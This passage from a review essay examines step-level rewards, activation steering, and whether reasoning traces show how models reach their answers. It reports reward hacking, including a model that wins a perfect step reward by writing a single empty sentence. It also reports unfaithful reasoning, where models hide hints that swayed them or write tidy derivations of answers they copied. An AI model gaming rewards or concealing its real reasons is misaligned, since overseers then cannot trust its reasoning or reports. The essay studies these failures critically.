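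Learning to divide problems into parts may also help a model when it answers without dividing them. In another experiment, the researchers used division in training only for problems that the model solved less than 25% of the time by ordinary reasoning. This model did over 10% better on a test of ordinary reasoning than one trained only with ordinary reasoning. Since training only with ordinary reasoning had lowered the score, some of the difference may come from avoiding that decline.

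### Rewards for individual steps

A reward for the final answer is the same whether the steps leading to it were sound or lucky. Process supervision gives more precise feedback, which researchers first hoped to get by having people judge each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It multiplied correctly to get 12, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

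They also trained two types of reward model, which are language models that score other models' solutions. One type was trained on whether the final answer was correct, and the other on solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, 1,560 in all. The scores could be used to select among 96 attempts at a problem, or as the reward in further training.

| Method | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
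|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained on human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Trained on final answers, outcome reward model chooses | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Trained on human solutions, outcome reward model chooses | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Trained on human solutions, step reward model chooses | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then training with the outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
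| Human solutions, then training with the step reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Supervising only final answers produced nearly as many right answers but much more faulty reasoning. The gap in faulty reasoning is uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if only mistakes that both raters marked counted, and rise to 31.7% if either rater's mark were enough.

Human step labels added little once a reward model was in use. The scores of a reward model trained on outcome labels agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

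OpenAI then collected far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 judgments of steps in 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and easy to verify and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

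The reward model trained on step labels chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The outcome model had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, and training on step labels again gave better results.

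The study deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Its results therefore show that a model that judges steps can choose well among finished solutions, but they don't show that rewarding steps teaches a model to reason well. Lightman and colleagues still argued that process supervision could make models both safer and more capable, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Ought had argued for supervising process in the same hope, and the study added evidence from mathematics.

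Their labels fit poorly with the human habit of noticing and correcting mistakes. Labellers stopped at the first mistake, and the overall score multiplied the scores of all the steps. A solution that corrected an error would therefore score low, much like one that never recovered. Reasoning models' traces contain many abandoned attempts, and scoring them this way discourages the backtracking that training on Countdown strengthened.

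### Who decides whether a step is good

Human labels are expensive, so most later work estimates them automatically. The common method, which *Athena* (2025) describes, takes a solution up to some step, has a model finish it T times, and scores the step by

δ = (number of completions that reach the correct answer) / T.

This measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, not whether the step is right. Suppose one step in a trace for the parcel errand is to reach the post office at 13:30. If six of eight completions correct the plan to account for the lunch break, the bad step scores 0.75. A weak model may also fail to solve the problem from a correct step. *Athena* reduces such errors by keeping only the labels on which a weak and a strong model agree.

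Other methods do not use separate labels for each step. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives a reward for each step from final-answer labels and keeps updating that reward as the model trains. *FaithMed* (2026) uses step rewards in medicine. A judge applies the relevant parts of a written rubric to each step and compares the step with alternatives made from similar evidence.

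The meaning of process supervision depends on how steps are scored. A person who marks a step as reasonable endorses a way of thinking, whereas a score based on completions measures only how often the step leads to the right answer, so it is outcome supervision applied to each step. Training on these scores may produce better models, but it doesn't favor steps that look human, and it isn't possible for questions whose answers nobody knows.

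### How models game the rewards

A step-level reward model is itself a language model with blind spots. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME problems using only such a model's scores as the reward. They did this with two publicly available reward models.

The first, Skywork, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. During training, the score it gave rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. The researchers then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The average had been 0.25 before training, so rewording removed 43% of the gain, and the researchers attribute that share to style. The other 57% remained, but accuracy was too low for most of it to reflect correct reasoning.

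The second reward model, from the Qwen family, is built to find the first wrong step, and each solution gets the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the score reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the trained model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes.

Direct tests gave some warning of this. Both reward models usually ignored harmless rewording. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched, the Qwen score fell by 0.85 on average and the Skywork score by 0.45. Yet removing the question lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. Resistance to one attack didn't predict resistance to another. Adding 100 tokens chosen to raise the score, typically connecting words such as "Therefore", worked on the smaller Skywork model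 but not on the Qwen model, even though ordinary training exploited the Qwen model completely.

The set-up made good reasoning hard to learn. A model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so it had few correct solutions to reinforce, and the reward was not tied to checked answers. A stronger model trained on easier problems might have found good reasoning before it found the loophole. But exploiting the loophole would still have earned reward, and Liang and colleagues' first division reward shows that a reward tied to checked answers can have a loophole too.

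Rewards for critiques have similar problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised this reward while its judgments got worse.

### Where step rewards stand in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also concluded that a learned judge of steps inevitably leads to gaming and needs repeated retraining. R1 succeeded without process reward models, which made rewarding only the outcome look like the simpler choice.

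Researchers have kept working on step rewards, but many newer methods leave the answer check in control. *VeriGate* (2026) presents the problem as how to add detailed feedback without losing the reliability of checked answers. The simplest combination is a weighted sum, which *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests in small models:

R = λ × R(process) + (1 − λ) × R(outcome).

With λ at 0.9, a wrong answer whose steps look perfect gets a reward of 0.9, while a right answer whose steps look bad gets 0.1. With λ at 0.1, these rewards are reversed, but the process reward has little influence. Posterior GRPO, a method described in the same 2026 survey, avoids this trade-off for code by counting the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct.

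A judge can also redirect credit without adding any reward of its own. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a system for online research in which a main agent assigns questions to subagents and combines their reports. The only reward is for a correct final answer. If every subagent shares it equally, a misleading report gains credit whenever the main agent manages to ignore it, and a useful one loses credit whenever the main agent wastes it. A judge therefore labels each report, and the label limits the advantage A that the subagent inherits:

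- A helpful report gets max(A, 0), so a failed answer can't count against it.
- A harmful report gets min(A, 0), so a successful answer can't count for it.
- A neutral report gets A unchanged.

On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points over equal sharing and cut the number of sequential steps by 24.5%. The judge is given the reference answer, so the method works only for training questions with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) goes further. It divides one final reward into shares for a fixed list of subtasks and concentrates each share around the step where that subtask mattered most.

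### Whether explicit decomposition survives

Liang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens to written decomposition when only the answer to the original problem counts. They measured how often the solution call explicitly worked through the listed subproblems, as instructed. They then repeated the longer training run, rewarding a solution positively only if it explicitly worked through the subproblems and got the final answer right.

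| Qwen3-4B | Explicitly works through the subproblems (%) | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1 | 40.7 | 72.2 |
| Trained on the final answer | 42.6 | 51.3 | 81.6 |
| Trained with the explicit format required | 92.1 | 45.2 | 77.3 |

As the model got better at using divisions of a problem into subproblems, its responses followed them less explicitly. Requiring the format made the steps visible again but lowered pass@1 by 6.1 points. The rule penalised even correct answers that lacked a label, and the researchers didn't try a less strict one.

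The measure detects only labels such as "subproblem 2", so it can miss solutions that follow the plan without labels and count ones that use the labels without following the plan. In a worked example from Liang and colleagues, the solution keeps the labels but doesn't divide the work among the subproblems. The model finds the answer, 55, while working on the first of five subproblems and writes that this "seems to directly solve the problem". It then goes through the remaining headings anyway, adding speculation about geometry that the problem doesn't need.

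Self-checking can also become less visible. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen at first wrote out its checks, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which was too high. Later in training, it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer. It may still have been comparing each result with the target, but readers could no longer see the comparison.

Models still decompose problems under these rewards. Pang and colleagues found subgoal setting in nearly every response after training on correct answers, though they counted any sign of splitting a problem into steps, which is a much easier standard to meet than following a list. Training may preserve the splitting that helps the model reach the answer without rewarding the rest, including headings that mainly help a reader, which would reconcile these results.

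Training a model to divide tasks looks more promising when division does something the model can't easily do in a single trace. In the system by Wu and colleagues, a subagent reads pages of search results and returns a short report, which keeps the rest out of the main agent's context. That system improved with no bonus for delegating. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did use bonuses to train its model Kimi K2.5, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). One bonus rewarded work that ran faster in parallel, and another rewarded subagents for finishing. The developers reduced both to zero during training so that the model couldn't keep earning them by creating pointless subtasks, and splitting a task then increased the reward only if it led to a better result.

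## Changing a model's internal activations to alter how it reasons

A developer can turn activation steering on for a single step and then off again, whereas training changes the model's weights for every later problem.

### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (28 in one small model that four of the studies below use). After each layer, the token has an internal state, a list of well over a thousand numbers. To build a steering vector for a behaviour such as backtracking, researchers average the states from places where the model backtracks and subtract the average from elsewhere:

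v = (average state with the behaviour) − (average state without it).

While the model writes, they replace the state at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the state the model computed, v is the direction, α sets how far the state moves along v, and h′ is what the next layer receives. A positive α should make the behaviour more likely and a negative α less likely. If states had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) during backtracking and (1, 2) otherwise, v would be the difference, (2, −1). With α at 0.5, a state of (1, 2) would become (2, 1.5).

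Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, changed the activations of three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. GPT-4o marked where each reasoning behaviour occurred in traces for 500 tasks. The researchers used the average activations at those points to build a vector for each behaviour. They included the token just before the behaviour began, because activations there may determine what the model does next. They then picked the layer where adding the vector most changed the model's predictions, skipping early layers whose vectors mostly reflected particular words.

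On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples made those behaviours more frequent, and subtracting the vectors made them less frequent. The researchers did not measure whether the answers improved.

### CREST and the heads that track checking

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced CREST in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. The method works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens.

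1. A program splits traces into steps at blank lines. It labels a step "non-linear" if it contains one of ten phrases, such as "Wait", "Let me verify" or "another approach".
2. For each head, a simple classifier tries to predict the label from the head's output at the end of the step. For some heads it is right more than 85% of the time. On randomly chosen tokens it does little better than chance.
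3. For the heads with the best classifiers, the researchers average the output over non-linear steps and filter out some of the noise. This gives a direction v for each head.
4. After each step of a new trace, CREST removes the part of the head's output x that lies along v.

If v has length 1, the last operation is

x′ = c × [x − (x·v)v],

where x·v measures how much of x lies along v, and c restores the original length of x. Apart from the rescaling, this is the earlier formula with α set to −(x·v), so nobody has to tune α.

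CREST reduces how often models check their work or backtrack. It treats checking and backtracking as one behavior, and none of the ten phrases identifies planning or setting subgoals.

In one example, a model solved a problem in 17 steps. Suppressing the direction cut this to 12 steps and strengthening it raised it to 45, with the right answer each time. Making the same changes in the heads with the worst classifiers barely affected the number of steps, which is good evidence that the chosen heads influence trace length. Zhang and colleagues did not report accuracy for that control, or for random directions in the chosen heads.

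The table shows some of the main results. The R1 models are small ones derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | AMC maths | 72.5 → 90.0 | −37.6% |
| R1-1.5B | MATH500 | 84.0 → 84.8 | −25.3% |
| R1-7B | AIME 2022–24 | 44.4 → 44.4 | −30.8% |
| R1-32B | Graduate-level science | 32.3 → 40.9 | −12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2022–24 | 78.0 → 78.0 | −8.6% |
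| Qwen3-30B | Programming | 66.5 → 73.1 | +0.1% |

The largest gain, 17.5 points, amounts to seven problems on a test of 40. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the median gain is about 2 points, and in six accuracy hardly moved. The paper reports a 10-point gain for R1-1.5B on the 2025 AIME in one table but only 3.3 points in another. The reductions in length are more consistent, with shorter traces in 19 of the 20 combinations. In those 19, extra computation can't explain the gains in accuracy.

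A cruder method, which lowers the probability of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" without changing the model's internal states, achieves some of the same effect. With R1-1.5B, it scored 24.4% on the 2022–24 AIME, compared with 20.0% for CREST. With R1-7B, it lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 10 points, while CREST did not lower it, and it usually saved fewer tokens than CREST.

### Whether the keywords find real reflection

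A model may write "wait" without being inclined to reconsider. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with R1-1.5B. They took 541 points where keywords had indicated reflection or a change of approach, and had the model continue ten times from the text before each one. At 54% of the points, the behaviour appeared in none of the ten continuations. It appeared in at least eight of them at only 36 points (6.7%).

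They then built a vector from those 36 points and subtracted it during generation. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy on MATH500 was 49.6%, compared with 42.6% for a vector built from all the points. Vectors from equally small random samples of points averaged 42.5%, so the improvement came from choosing better points. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and some further filtering, the results were:

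| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average words | Reflection keywords per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8 | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2 | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| Vector from all keyword matches | 73.4 | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Vector from the stable points | 78.4 | 1,008 | 10.7 |

The prompt removed more than a third of the keywords and raised accuracy by 6.4 points, although Zhuang and colleagues conclude that reflection resists control by prompting. The gain from steering also depends on the token limit. In the CREST experiments, the same model scored 84.0% on MATH500 without steering, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Much of the rise from 60.8% to 78.4% therefore probably came from finishing before the cut-off. That is useful when tokens are expensive, but it doesn't mean steering let the model solve problems it couldn't have solved with more tokens.

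### Choosing the correction as the model reasons

CREST intervenes after every step, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes both the timing and the direction of the intervention depend on the model's current state, h. The system compresses h into a short code z, which has ten numbers for a model with 7 billion weights and five for one with 1.5 billion. A small reward network then estimates R(z), the probability that the final answer will be correct. The researchers trained this network on traces labelled only as right or wrong, not for checking or any other habit.

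In most set-ups, the system intervenes if R(z) is below 0.9 or if the model gave its top choice for the previous token a probability below 0.72. It then moves the code in the direction that raises the estimate fastest:

z′ = z + α × ∇R / ‖∇R‖.

The gradient ∇R points in the direction that increases R fastest, and dividing it by its length means that α alone sets the size of each move. The system makes one to four such moves, converts the total change back to the full size of h, and adds it to h. The system therefore computes a new v at each intervention.

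The table compares no steering, steering at every token, and steering only when the system detects a problem. Each figure is the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Test | 7B: none | 7B: always | 7B: selective | 1.5B: none | 1.5B: always | 1.5B: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
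| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 32.3 | 30.8 | 39.4 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 22.7 |
| AMC maths | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Inequalities | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |

The median gain from selective steering is about 7 points and the largest is 14. Steering at every token lowered the smaller model's score on five of the six tests, so the timing matters. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, because the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,600 tokens per problem with or without steering. Each problem did take 1.35 times as long with steering.

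The experiments lacked a control that applied a random push of the same size at the same moments. The model always wrote its most probable token, so it had one attempt per problem, and even a meaningless push could change the rest of its solution. In a sample of 398 problems, steering turned 17.3% from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong. The researchers also set the size and number of pushes separately for each model and test, with α ranging from 0.1 to 1.4. If they chose these settings by their scores on the test problems, some of the gain is luck.

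### Directions from brain recordings

In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) derived directions partly from existing fMRI recordings, which track blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The recordings came from ten adults who had each judged about 70 deductions. Some were syllogisms with invented words: all blons are pink, all pink things are young, Ken is a blon, so Ken is pink. Others involved ordering, such as working out who is slower than whom from three comparisons.

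The researchers focused on frontal and parietal regions that earlier studies had linked to deduction. Language regions would have been less suitable because logical reasoning and language rely on distinct brain systems. Kean et al. (2026) found this using brain imaging and tests of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language. The main experiments used models that answered "True" or "False" immediately, without a reasoning trace.

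For each person and layer, the researchers fitted a matrix W that predicts the brain response y from the model's state x. They then took problems that the person had got right and the model had got wrong. In the simplest version of the method, the direction is

v = Wᵀ(y − Wx).

The term in brackets is the gap between the recorded response and the predicted one, and Wᵀ converts that gap into a change in the model's state. The direction of that change depends on both sets of data because W does. The default version reduces the angle between Wx and y instead of the gap.

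Following these directions corrected every initial error by six models, but the procedure relied on knowing the right answer. A program moved the state in up to 200 small steps, tested the answer every five steps, and stopped as soon as it was right. It could try this with recordings from several people. Since there were only two possible answers, many directions would eventually work. Random directions, and directions computed from random data instead of the recordings, also corrected some errors, but fewer, especially when the program could move the state only a short way. Recordings from language regions also worked less well than those from reasoning regions. When applied to answers that were already right, the procedure made 1.6% to 37.6% of them wrong, depending on how far it could move the state.

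A fairer test averages the successful directions and adds the average to the model's activations on new problems, where the program doesn't know the answer. This improved four of the six models and did nothing for the other two. Random directions failed, even when the researchers tuned their strength in the same way. The researchers did not try an ordinary steering vector, computed from the model's own states on right and wrong answers, so the recordings may not be necessary for this gain.

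The headline figure of 13 points comes from fine-tuning, not from steering. Ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights were trained on the correct labels, either alone or with an extra reward for bringing Wx closer to the brain response. On new problems of the same two kinds, the brain data added an average of 2.2 points (range 0.5 to 6.4). The 13-point gain is for one model, Mistral-7B, on "if P then Q" problems of a kind not used in training. It is the difference between the model's best score in five runs with brain data (83.7%) and its best in five runs without (70.5%).

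Part of the average gain does not depend on brain data, since replacing the recordings with random data also beat using labels alone, though by significantly less than the real recordings did. Using the correct labels as the target for the internal states worked no better than random data. The brain data still helped when the researchers gave Mistral-7B up to 192 extra labelled problems, although they ran the experiment only once for each amount. The benefit seems confined to deduction, because scores on general tests of knowledge, school maths and programming barely changed.

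The training also didn't consistently improve how well the models' states predict brain activity, the standard measure of how brain-like a model is. Xiao and colleagues point out that people make mistakes too, and that their method corrects the model only where it was wrong. It uses human data to improve accuracy, which isn't the same as making a model reason as people do.

### Whether anyone steered decomposition

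None of these studies built a direction for decomposition. Venhoff and colleagues did not label it, and CREST's phrases identify only checking and changes of approach. One likely reason is that backtracking often starts at a recognisable word, whereas decomposition organises a whole trace, so there is no single moment at which to record it. The brain recordings don't help, because participants usually answered within one to three seconds and fMRI is too slow to show which part of a problem they solved first.

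Latent Reward Steering changes a model's activations without specifying a behaviour in advance. GPT-4o compared steered and unsteered traces for the same 398 problems, looking for five habits. The share of traces that corrected course was 20 percentage points higher with steering, and the shares that checked the problem's constraints and verified the solution were each 10 points higher. Li and colleagues report no increase in the other two habits, planning and decomposition.

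One example involves splitting a problem into cases. Nine players each choose one of three ice-cream flavours, with more choosing chocolate than vanilla, more choosing vanilla than strawberry, and at least one choosing each. The unsteered model accepted only the split 5, 3, 1. It rejected 6, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2, which also satisfy the conditions. The steered model kept all three and got the right answer. Both models divided the problem into cases, and steering helped the model judge each case.

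More checking or a better final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *ChainSearch* (2026) notes that directions for reflection can raise accuracy indirectly, but they represent reflection, not correctness. In another example from Li and colleagues, the steered model had to compare a sum of three terms with 1, given positive a, b and c that add up to 1. It chose the right relation, but its proof assumed that the cube root of 1 + b − c can never exceed 1, which is false whenever b is larger than c. The reward network was trained only on whether final answers were correct, so its training didn't penalise flawed proofs that reached the right answer.

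## Whether human-like reasoning text shows how the answer was reached

A model can write a neat derivation for an answer it reached some other way. Four properties of a trace are easy to confuse: whether its steps are correct, whether a person can easily follow it (legibility), whether it reflects what actually produced the answer (faithfulness), and whether it resembles the way people reason. The parcel errand shows how a trace can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the user adds, "I think it's 12:35", which happens to be right.

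| What the model does | Correct | Legible | Faithful | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 12:35 from the user, then writes a tidy derivation of it | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tests every minute back from 14:10, in abbreviations and two languages | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tests every minute back from 14:10, in plain English | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adds up the three stages, forgets the lunch break and answers 13:20 | no | yes | yes | yes |

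The tidy derivation is the most reassuring of these traces, but readers learn the least about the model from it. The model might have defended 12:50 just as neatly if the user had suggested it. The wrong trace is more useful because readers can see where the lunch break should have been included.

Reasoning text doesn't always need to show how the model reached its answer. Someone who only wants a departure time can check the times in the steps against a clock, and a proof that Lean accepts is valid however the model found it. The text does need to show this when checking the steps can't answer the question, such as whether the model would get the next errand right without a suggestion from the user.

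It is easier to measure whether a reasoning trace is legible than whether it shows how the answer was reached, because researchers can ask readers or use another model as a stand-in. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) combines a trace's length, repetition and backtracking with a test of whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. On this measure, backtracking makes a trace less legible, although it is one of the human habits developers try to build in.

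### Which traces people find easy to follow

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps a model with what helps a reader. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on questions about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time. Each model learned from four kinds of trace in turn:

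- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, where R1 had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, given the problem, the trace and the answer
- short traces from a program that picks out the relevant facts, which are correct by construction

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all four models except Qwen3-8B. The program's traces were among the least useful. Separate groups of 25 people then read five examples of one kind of trace and rated them from 1 to 5.

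| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustrating | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers liked R1's traces least and the program's traces best, which is roughly the reverse of how useful the traces were as training data. Bhambri and colleagues call the ratings for gaps and consistency "faithfulness", but a reader who sees only the reasoning text can't tell whether it produced the answer.

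The evidence is limited to one set of short questions and models with no more than 8 billion weights. The paper reports 100 participants in some places and 125 in another, where it also mentions five groups, but it gives ratings from only four. It labels the figures medians, which most of them can't be if people gave whole-number ratings. Length could also explain both results, since R1's traces are long and the summaries are short by design. A long trace tires a reader and gives a model more tokens to compute with, whatever its style.

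Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces to improve accuracy and write separate explanations for users. That seems sensible if the aim is to give users something pleasant to read, but the explanations are another text that may leave something out.

Reasoning text that is easy to read is also not necessarily easy to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this with 50 people. GPT-5 answered 27 problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, each in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, reasoning that began with a plan, and least-to-most prompting. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error in 42 of the traces.

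Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but plain step-by-step traces better helped them detect and locate errors. With the preferred formats, they more often reported errors in correct traces, and they showed high trust but little willingness to check.

Visible decomposition made people feel better informed but did not make them better reviewers. This matters for the argument that models should reason like their users, which assumed that familiar reasoning would be easier to correct. However, the traces averaged fewer than four steps, so there was little to decompose. Headings may help more in a 400-step trace, where a reader has to find the relevant part before checking it.

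### Training on traces that belong to another problem

If reasoning traces help because a model works through their meaning, training it on traces about the wrong problem should ruin its answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* using mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch to write out a search and then a path through a 30-by-30 grid.

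The search follows a standard method called A\*. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the cell n with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each line of a trace adds a cell to the list or closes one. A checker replays the lines and rejects the trace at the first illegal move, such as closing a cell that was never on the list.

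For comparison, the researchers shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each problem kept the correct path for its maze, but the search before it came from a different maze. They trained on 500,000 mazes of one type, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The table gives results on new mazes of the same type. "Valid" is the percentage of correct solutions that came with a legal search.

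| Mazes and traces | Solved (%) | Valid (%) | Solved after reinforcement learning (%) | Valid after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, right traces | 79.9 | 97.1 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Without loops, shuffled traces | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Cave-like, right traces | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| Cave-like, shuffled traces | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

Models trained on shuffled traces did at least as well as models trained on correct traces, and much better on cave-like mazes. Traces still helped, since a model trained on loop-free mazes without them solved only 10.0%. On cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning made the model trained on correct traces far more accurate, but the share of its solutions with a legal search fell by almost half.

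The link between a valid search and a correct answer also weakened on harder problems. In a smaller experiment with correct traces, 87.9% of correct solutions had a valid search when the maze required a search length seen in training. The figure was 51.8% for the longest searches tested, so a reader who had learned to trust the traces on ordinary mazes would have been misled on difficult ones.

The checker marks a whole trace invalid for one slip in a search thousands of tokens long, so the falling percentages don't show that the traces had become meaningless. The shuffled traces are stronger evidence, because the models solved the maze even though the content of the traces had nothing to do with it.

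It isn't clear why unrelated text helps, but Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. Accuracy fell when they shuffled only a small share of the traces, and recovered as the share approached 100%. But a consistent form isn't always enough. In earlier experiments, padding with spaces didn't help GPT-3 with arithmetic, and training on solutions with invented formulas badly damaged a small Gemma model. The maze models had also learned no human language, so they had no existing connection between words and meanings to draw on. Fine-tuning an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, on the mazes gave broadly similar results, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to small models. The maze results show that a trace can raise accuracy without describing the solution, but not that most traces work that way.

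### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

The usual test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the experimenter knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer or a pattern in the worked examples could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. A typical version has four steps:

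1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is

acknowledgment rate = (changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers).

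Studies use different denominators when calculating how often explanations mention a hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests medical questions, includes all explanations, even those from models that ignored the hint. Its rates aren't comparable with rates calculated only from cases where the answer changed.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more faithful.

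Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 attempts. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Across the models, the share was 53.9% for hints that gave a user's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" hints.

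These rates depend on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and for hints involving a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more than chance would predict. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come from how they classified cases.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the influence and then suppressing it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the mentions, which is a problem for the plan to write separate explanations.

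Whether a hint is harmful or helpful also affects how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reviewer could have used its reasoning text to detect most harmful hints, but the text would have been a poor guide to how R1 solved the puzzles.

Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These low rates are compatible with the poor results on hints because the hint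 test counts only cases where a hidden influence affected the answer, while the paired questions include many where the model knew the answer. The paired questions also detect an influence only if it produces a contradiction.

Researchers can also plant a mistake in the trace, as in the 2023 experiment on separate model calls. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. This ambiguity is serious for reasoning models, since *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that they mostly recover from such changes, though a change of style can still disrupt their reasoning.

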